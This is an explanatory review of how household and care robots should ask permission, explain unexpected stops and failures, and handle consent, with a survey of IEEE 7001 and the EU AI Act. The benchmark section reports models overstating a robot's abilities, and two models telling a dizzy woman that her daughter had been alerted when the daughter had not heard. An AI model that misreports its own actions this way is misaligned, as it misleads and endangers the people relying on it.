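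Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. The highest-rated kind, at 4.38, gave only the circumstances that mattered to the decision, for example that the robot cannot open the dishwasher with its hands full. Adding an unnecessary next step lowered the rating to 4.06, and listing everything the robot currently believed lowered it to 3.88. Explanations that listed all the robot's current intentions scored 3.34, and those that named only the goal or only the action scored below 1.6. Naming the action adds little when anyone watching can already see the robot opening the dishwasher. A permission request such as "May I open the back door?" also names only the action, so it needs to include the reason.

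High ratings for an explanation do not show that it helped people decide. In experiments by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even if the reason contained no information. A better test would include some requests that people should refuse and count how many they approved with each kind of explanation.

### Preferences after months of interruptions

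None of these people lived with the robot. The online participants read about it or watched it for a few minutes, and those who met the Temi spent about an hour in the study. Participants could say that a robot in a story should have asked without having to deal with the interruption themselves. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that stories are a weaker guide than real experience, and they want studies of people whose own robots fail.

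The closest evidence on repeated interruptions comes from *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), in which 38 people worked in pairs on Lego models while a robot, controlled by a hidden operator, carried instructions and bricks between them. For 20 minutes, the robot had a problem on every second trip and asked for help, for instance by saying that it was stuck and needed a push. It asked 112 times and got help every time, although one pair ignored it until the experimenter told them to follow its instructions. The pairs were more engaged at first because the robot needed their help, but the frequent requests soon annoyed them.

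If people get annoyed within 20 minutes, a household robot has to ask only about the cases that matter. A robot that met ten unexpected conditions a day and asked about all of them would reach its fiftieth question on the fifth day. In Anthropic's test of a programming agent, people who had answered that many requests refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

People's wish to be consulted about safety is therefore probably a better guide for designers than their wish for detailed reasons every time. Real dangers should be rare in a home, so asking about them would seldom interrupt people. Explaining every small change in full would interrupt them often, and they might stop listening. The robot could instead explain each change in one sentence and give more detail when asked.

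### Who in a household may give permission

The person most willing to help a robot is usually the one who gave it the last command. In the Lego experiment, that person helped in 90% of cases and the person standing closer helped in 79%, though they were often the same person. Bajones and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should first ask whoever gave the last command, then whoever is nearest.

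Asking the last person who gave the robot a command is a good rule when it needs a push, but a poor one when it needs permission. That person may be a six-year-old who wants the back door open. In the wet counter example, the owner gave the last command, but the painter would lose a morning's work if the robot continued.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider the related question of who may overrule a robot that has refused an order. They would let a user overrule a refusal that protects only the user. If the order would endanger other people, the user may not overrule the refusal, because those people have not agreed to the risk. If the order would damage the robot, the user may insist only in an emergency, and it also matters who owns the robot. Anyone who overrules a refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability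 for the result.

One of Slavkovik and colleagues' own examples is hard to fit into this scheme. A robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is about to run the red. They think its blind owner should not be able to make it cross, even though the danger is mainly to the owner. The exception makes sense if the owner does not know about the driver. People can accept a risk to themselves only if they know what it is, so the robot has to explain the danger before letting them overrule it.

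By the same reasoning, a robot needs only one resident's approval to put the groceries on the table, but that isn't enough for letting the dogs out if an open door also puts a toddler or a neighbour at risk.

*When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) applies the law of consent to robots. Under that law, children, people with mental disorders and people who are drunk are deemed unable to consent. Consent must also be voluntary, and people can attach conditions to it or withdraw it at any time. A robot that stores the household's permissions must also store these limits and keep track of who never agreed. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may record video of a guest who had no part in setting it up. In the privacy interviews, three people suggested that everyone in the household should agree on the robot's limits together.

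### Whether silence counts as consent

Sarathy and colleagues use distinctions from the law of private wrongs, such as trespass and battery. Three of them matter here:

- *Actual consent* means that the person really is willing. They may say so or show it, for instance by holding out an empty glass.
- *Apparent consent* means that the person is not willing, or has not thought about it, but someone else reasonably believes that they are.
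- *Presumed consent* means that someone knows the person has not consented but reasonably believes they would if asked. The usual case is an emergency, such as pushing a child out of the path of a car.

Silence does not prove that a person actually consents. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that the passenger associates with a past trauma, and the passenger says nothing. The driver might be able to claim apparent consent in court, but Sarathy and colleagues call the consent reluctant at best. They think the driver should look for another route if the passenger shows signs of reluctance, such as closed eyes.

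A robot should treat silence as agreement only if it has at least detected that the person heard it. Suppose a robot says it will put the groceries on the table unless someone objects. If the owner looks up, hears the whole sentence and goes back to reading, the silence is some evidence that the owner agrees, but it is no evidence if the owner is in the shower.

When nobody has heard the question, the robot can rely only on presumed consent. The law sets a high standard for presumed consent, and outside emergencies the act generally has to be minor and customary. Putting bags on a table easily qualifies, but opening the back door and leaving it open does not. The robot should keep the door closed until somebody answers, even if the dogs have to wait.

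### A question with a deadline

If a person does not respond in an emergency, that may be a reason for the robot to act. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a four-legged robot for older people who live alone. When the robot detects a possible emergency, it stops moving, turns on a yellow light and asks, "Are you okay?" If the person says "okay" or presses a button, it goes back to normal. If they say "help", it raises the alarm at once. If they do not answer before a deadline, it also raises the alarm and can email and text their contacts.

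The system gives the person less time to answer when the evidence is stronger. It assigns 0.55 points to a fall, 0.50 to distressed speech, 0.35 to prolonged lying and 0.25 to closed eyes, then adds the points for all signs currently active, up to a maximum of 1. The person has 20 seconds to answer if the total is at least 0.90, 40 seconds if it is at least 0.70 but below 0.90, and 60 seconds if it is lower. Closed eyes alone are enough to start the check.

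New evidence can bring the deadline forward but never push it back. Suppose the robot detects a fall and sets a deadline of 60 seconds. Seven seconds later, it detects that the person is lying down. The total is now 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, so the new deadline is 7 + 20 = 27 seconds after the fall. If detecting that the person was lying down had not shortened the deadline, the robot would still have raised the alarm at 60 seconds, even though the record of the fall expires after 30.

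This default is the opposite of the one for the back door, for two reasons. A person who has collapsed cannot answer, so silence is evidence of a possible emergency. An unnecessary phone call also does much less harm than leaving someone on the floor all night. Most people would probably want the call, which is what presumed consent requires.

False alarms could still undermine the system. The robot checks on anyone whose eyes have been closed for five seconds, but a person asleep in an armchair may not hear its question. If an owner naps every afternoon and sleeps through the question one time in ten, the robot will raise about three false alarms a month, and the daughter who gets the messages may start to take them less seriously. Meng and colleagues suggest repeating the question before raising the alarm and considering whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

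Someone who has hit their head may wrongly say "okay" out of habit, and the system then ends the check and deletes the record of the fall. It might be safer to ask a second question after a fall, or to tell a relative anyway.

All 105 automated tests of the rules and timing worked as intended, and so did 25 staged trials. But one researcher performed every staged trial, in front of a fixed camera about 1.2 metres away. No older people took part, and Meng and colleagues did not test ordinary activities such as napping.

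### How current models handle these choices

Vision-language models can already make many of these decisions for a simulated robot. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested these models in 750 household episodes, with another language model playing the residents.

When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot may ask first or make one attempt that is low-risk and easy to reverse. If a resident asks for "that box over there" and there are two boxes, the robot can bring one and swap it if it was wrong. But it must ask before throwing something away, changing a device's settings or touching anything private. This is close to what participants wanted in the complexity stories. It is also often easier for a robot to judge whether an action can be reversed than to judge its full consequences.

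The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of all episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 82.0%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, passed 69.3%, and the older GPT-4o passed only 24.3%. Episodes with ambiguous instructions were among the easiest. The best models from each developer passed about 88% of them on average, though this figure counts throwing away the wrong papers the same as bringing the wrong cup.

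In these episodes, a robot also loses little by asking questions. One that asked about every ambiguous instruction and followed the answer would pass them all. The residents do not tire of questions, because each episode begins with a history in which the robot has always behaved correctly.

The models did worse when several people were involved. Even GPT-6 Astra passed only 77% of the episodes designed to test this. In an episode from another part of the benchmark, Margaret asks the robot to leave her notebook where it is, and Arthur then asks for it. The robot should leave the notebook there, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading it without moving it. A robot faces much the same problem with the owner and the painter.

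Models also overestimated what the robot could do. When one resident asked the robot to make sure she stopped at twenty past ten, all six leading models replied that they would come and tell her, although the robot had no alarm or timer. Overestimates like this can keep a robot from asking for help when it needs it.

Some of the people interviewed about safety wanted a robot to fetch a responsible adult in an emergency. The most common failure in the safety episodes was trying to handle the emergency alone instead. In one episode, a woman in a wheelchair feels shaky and dizzy and asks for something sweet while her daughter Claire is in her bedroom. Kim and colleagues compare eight attempts at this episode. The robot brought an apple in all eight. In four, it also went to Claire and told her, and she came. In the other four, it called to Claire from a room where she could not hear it. In two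 of those, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3 then told the woman that Claire knew. The robot should have gone to the bedroom and waited for Claire to answer before saying so.

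## What standards and laws require a robot to explain

People want a robot to give reasons when its task goes wrong, but few rules require its makers to provide them. The most detailed rules are in IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), but following it is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply directly to few robots. Neither has a general rule that a robot must ask someone before it continues after an unexpected condition.

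### Five groups of people

IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, from 0 (none) up to 5, separately for five groups. *IEEE P7001*, the paper on the draft, explains what each group needs:

- Users need a simple way to understand what the robot is doing and why.
- Bystanders and the wider public need to know that they are dealing with a machine. At the first level the robot must identify itself as an autonomous system, and higher levels add information about the data it records.
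- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the robot, which may extend to its source code.
- Accident investigators need a record of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret that record, and may want to see how the maker assessed ethical risks.

A robot can score high for one group and low for another. In a worked example, a fictional company planning a vacuum cleaner robot for hospitals aims for level 4 for lawyers and level 3 for certifiers and investigators. It aims for only levels 1 and 2 for users, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. At those levels, a nurse could not ask the robot why it had stopped in a doorway.

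Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a good manual and nothing else would pass. The paper warns that stating only "compliant with P7001" would therefore mislead people, and recommends that makers state the level for each group.

### A care robot that stops with the medicine

Suppose a care robot is bringing a man his heart tablets. In the kitchen, its camera read the right name on the box, but halfway down the hall the robot checks again, reads a different name and stops.

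*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) lists the user levels from a late draft of the standard, which hardly differs from the published version on this point. The table applies these levels to the stop in the hall.

| Level | What the user gets | What the man can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | He sees a robot standing in the hall. |
| 1 | General information, with scenarios | The manual explains that the robot stops if it cannot confirm a medicine's name. |
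| 2 | Interactive training material | He can try out a mismatched label in a simulation. |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | He asks why it stopped. "The label matched your tablets in the kitchen, but it doesn't match now." |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation | He asks what it will do if he says nothing. "I'll wait here for five minutes, then call your daughter." |
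| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user and the context | The robot tells him about the label as it stops, and speaks up because he is hard of hearing. |

The first two levels describe what the robot does in general, so the man cannot learn from them what happened today. Level 4 is useful because it lets him find out what the robot does by default when it gets no reply, before he has to rely on that default. The user levels are not cumulative, so a maker can offer the answers of level 3 without the training material of level 2.

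### Answering afterwards and asking beforehand

Now suppose the robot decides the second reading was only glare and delivers the box. The man swallows a tablet, feels dizzy and asks the robot why it brought him that medicine. The robot fully meets level 3 by replying, accurately, that the two readings disagreed and that it trusted the first.

Under this requirement, the robot must be able to answer, but it doesn't have to speak first or wait for a reply. The man had no reason to ask earlier because he didn't know about the second reading. At Level 5, the robot would have told him about it, but it could have kept explaining itself all the way to the bedside without stopping for approval.

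The standard has a narrower purpose. IEEE's published summary states the principle that it should "always be possible to understand why and how the system behaved". Safety rules, such as those on restarting factory robots, cover when a machine must wait for a person. Someone buying a care robot may not know that the standard and the safety rules are separate.

Perhaps few designers will build even the answering function. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems, and only 10 expected to provide level 3 in future. They then interviewed 22 of them about levels 1 to 3, using examples from content moderation and credit scoring. Only four thought the level they were shown was appropriate, and half thought it was appropriate under certain conditions. One interviewee asked about level 3, "but which granularity do you go for?" The interviews took place in late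 2021, before IEEE published the standard, and none of the examples involved a robot.

### What event recording adds

An explanation to the man helps him decide what to do. An investigator who arrives the next day needs evidence that doesn't depend on the robot's own account. The levels for investigators in *IEEE P7001* build on one another, and each would add something about the wrong tablets:

1. A recording of the robot's surroundings would show it stop in the hall and set off again.
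2. A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements would show both label readings, and whether anyone told it to continue.
3. A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions would show the decision to resume.
4. A log of the reasons for those decisions would show that the robot had put the mismatch down to glare.
5. Tools from the maker would help the investigator to visualise all this.

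The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for preventing another accident, because a robot that dismissed the second reading would need a different fix from one that never compared the two readings. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes simple recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why. The video that Cruise showed to officials had the same weakness.

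When a robot asks permission, the log should also record the exact words of the request and what the person could see at the time, because a logged "yes" proves very little if nobody knows what the person agreed to. The levels include user commands but not the questions that prompted them.

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that running an autonomous system without something like a flight recorder should be illegal. In a home, such a recorder may invade people's privacy by capturing a resident undressing or visitors talking.

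### Which robots the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes identifying people by their faces at a distance, sorting job applications and prioritising emergency patients.

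| Provision | What it requires | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, instructions for use | Information on the system's performance, limits, foreseeable risks and oversight | High-risk systems, such as AI safety components in surgical robots, or face identification in a patrol robot | 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I; 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III |
| Article 14, human oversight | A design that lets a person understand, override and stop the system | The same systems | The same dates |
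| Article 86, right to an explanation | A clear account of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Certain decisions about people that rely on most Annex III systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The date for Article 86 is less certain. The article is in a different chapter from those rules, and the Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the right depends on the high-risk classification and can have little effect before that classification applies.

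Most robots that could hit someone fall outside these direct duties. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to the part of Annex I that already included cars. EUROGIP explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI do not apply to products in that part. A care robot that only carries boxes is probably machinery, but one that its maker sells for a medical purpose may count as a medical device.

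In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and there is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Both are trade union officials arguing for stricter rules, but the gap they describe exists until the European Commission adds equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, which it has until August 2028 to do.

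### Instructions, oversight and the stop button

The instructions for use resemble level 1 of the IEEE standard. *Transparency in healthcare AI* counts 12 mandatory pieces of information in them. The instructions go to the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, so a hospital would receive those for a surgical robot but the patient would not. A person who uses a robot at home for private purposes is not a deployer either.

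Article 14 goes further because it concerns the system while it is running. The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much, decide not to follow that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. But if a surgical robot pauses after unexpected resistance, Article 14 requires only that the surgeon be able to intervene, not that the surgeon approve before the robot starts again.

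The Act does require approval first in one case. If a system identifies someone by their face at a distance, the deployer generally may not act on the match until two people have separately confirmed it. The EU could therefore have written a general permission rule for physical movement, but chose not to.

Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lives. The logs would give an investigator something like the second IEEE level, though the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

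### Whether the right to an explanation covers a decision to resume

Article 86 sounds like the rule that the man with the wrong tablets needs. It gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if four conditions hold:

- The deployer has taken a decision about them.
- The decision rests on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- It has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
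- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The man could easily meet the last condition, and perhaps the third. He would fail the second, since fetching medicine is not on the list. He may also fail the first, because if the robot resumed by itself, it is hard to call that a decision by the care company. It would be one if a nurse had pressed "continue".

Article 86 does not cover a robotaxi that pulls away after a collision, for the same reason. Annex III does mention AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but under critical infrastructure, which Article 86 excludes.

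The right might apply to other decisions that involve a robot. If guards turn a visitor away because a patrol robot matched her face to a list, she could ask for an explanation. So could a warehouse worker whose manager disciplines him because a monitoring system flagged how often he stopped the robots. In both cases the explanation concerns an organisation's decision about a person. A robot's decision to start moving again would almost never qualify, and even if it did, the explanation would come after the movement.

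### Why a request for permission must include an explanation

The law therefore leaves a robot's duty to explain mostly to its designers. A stronger basis for it comes from permission itself:

1. A person's permission makes an action more acceptable because that person has judged the action and accepted it.
2. Nobody can judge an action without knowing roughly what it is and what could go wrong.
3. After an unexpected condition, the robot often has information about both that the person lacks.
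4. A robot that has to get permission therefore has to share that information first.

If this is right, a duty to ask includes a duty to explain. A robot in the hall that asks only "May I continue?" has not really asked about the tablets, because the man would think he was approving the rest of a walk to his bedroom. The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" message similarly did not tell the operator what they would be approving by continuing.

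One objection is that people often approve things they do not understand. The man might tell the robot, "Do whatever you think best." That can be genuine permission, but he is letting the robot make decisions for him, and he needs to know which ones. He probably did not mean that the robot could guess which medicine he takes.

Another problem is how much he needs to know. A full account of the camera's image processing would make the one fact that matters hard to find. A workable rule is to tell him only what could reasonably change his answer, which includes the mismatched label but not the robot's battery level. If the robot can't tell why the readings differ, it should say so, because that could also change his answer.

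In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), which concerns software, not robots, 8 of 20 participants suggested that switching on a consent option should bring up a brief explanation of its consequences and let the user confirm or change the choice before it took effect. They hoped this would stop people from clicking through notices without reading them, although people can get into the habit of clicking through a second screen too.

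### When an explanation can replace asking

A robot doesn't necessarily have to ask permission whenever it explains an action. If it puts a parcel in the wrong room and tells the owner where it is and why, the owner can move it and has lost little by not being asked. For actions like this, a good explanation is often better than a question because it takes less attention and leaves the person free to object.

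The cost rule for notifying and asking shows how far this goes. With its invented values and a 5% chance of harm, notifying has an expected cost of 255 and asking costs 100. Suppose that a clearer explanation raises the chance that somebody steps in from 50% to 80%. The expected cost of the notice falls to

5 + 0.2 × 500 = 105,

which is almost as good as asking. But even the clearest explanation cannot prevent harm that happens before anyone can step in.

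How long people have to step in depends on whether the harm can be undone. The owner can correct the misplaced parcel tomorrow, but the man has only until he swallows the tablet, so an explanation sent to his daughter's phone may arrive too late.

Even a timely explanation can fail to replace permission. A robot might explain that it is about to throw out a box of old letters because the cupboard is full. The owner may understand the reason and still want the letters, and only the owner can decide what they are worth. The robot should pause and ask before an action that could cause irreversible harm, unless waiting would itself cause irreversible harm.

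### Experiments on explaining a robot's fault

A person who gets an explanation may still do the wrong thing. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations help people without robotics training find the right remedy. They simulated a robot carrying objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, with 30 failures covering five objects and six causes.

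They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the first round, since these were probably not novices. The remaining 70 watched three successful runs, then six failures with no explanation. They then saw twelve more failures with one of five kinds of explanation, and had to identify the cause and suggest a solution each time. When an object was out of sight, the explanations were along these lines:

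| Explanation | What the person read |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the objects where it was, but could not find the right one. |
| All three | It finished scanning, but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view. |

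Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved between the two rounds. Explanations with context improved people's ability to find the cause more than no explanation did (*p* = 0.0012, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference) and more than explanations that named the failed action without context (*p* = 0.014). Explanations with context also improved people's choice of remedy more than no explanation did (*p* = 0.007), but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over naming the failed action. An earlier experiment, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), did find that advantage.

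The evidence for adding history is weaker. History helped people find the cause, but its overall effect on choosing the remedy was not significant (*p* = 0.25). The full explanation helped most with faults inside the robot that people could not see, where it improved the choice of remedy compared with no explanation (*p* = 0.044). For visible problems, such as a cup that is too far away, people can often see the cause for themselves, and none of the explanations clearly improved their choice.

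In a second experiment, a small language model trained on kitchen failures wrote the explanations. 41 people diagnosed failures in an office, using the model's explanations, handwritten ones or none. Those who read the model's explanations improved much more at finding causes than those with no explanation (*p* = 0.0005). Their improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). The model's explanations did about as well as the handwritten ones, but the groups of 12 to 15 people were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

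These results support having a robot explain why it stopped when it needs a person's help. They provide less evidence about asking permission, because every failure had one correct remedy that an ordinary person could understand, and nobody had to decide whether continuing was too dangerous. Participants also saw their score after each failure, which people at home do not.

### Explanations that adapt to the listener

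Hearing the full explanation every time would become tiresome. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed a system that keeps a list of what each user has already learned about the robot. It writes a complete explanation, then looks for related items on the list. If it finds any, a language model shortens the explanation to suit what the user already knows. This is close to the adapted explanation at level 5 of the IEEE standard.

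The system also allows for forgetting. It estimates the chance that a user still remembers something after *t* days as

*P* = *e*^(−λ*t*),

where λ sets how fast memory fades. If λ is 0.01, the chance is 93% after a week and 74% after a month, so the robot would give more detail after the longer gap. A designer could choose a higher λ for elderly users.

Gebellí and colleagues tested the system on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. The two-step version shortened explanations only when the user had relevant knowledge. No real users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would understand the shorter explanations or remember anything.

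Shortening a permission request is riskier than shortening a notice. The man with the heart tablets may already know that the robot checks labels, so the robot can leave that out, but it must tell him that today's label failed the check. A safe rule would let the system leave out background knowledge but not the facts of the current event.

### Fluent explanations that are false

IEEE P7001's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, which excludes anything false or deceptive. Honesty is harder to guarantee when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what the robot did. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) therefore asks how a system derives its explanations and how anyone can know they match the actual reason.

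Ten versions of Das and colleagues' model gave the right explanation for about 82% of office failures on average. The model sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and sometimes attributed a failure to the object's position when the fault was in the robot's controller. Someone who believed the position was the problem would keep moving the object while the controller fault remained, whereas with no explanation they might have called a technician.

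A wrong explanation may also be more persuasive than no explanation. The paper on P7001 cites research in which tools for explaining a model made people overconfident in it. If a robot gives a convincing but false reason when it asks permission, people may approve more harmful actions than if it had given no reason.

Designers can reduce this risk by building the explanation from the logged reason for the decision, so that an investigator can later compare the two. That comparison comes too late to help the man, and even an accurate log can contain a mistaken reason. He is better protected if the explanation includes something he can check. The robot could hold out the box and say, "I read two different names on this label. Can you read it to me before you take any?"
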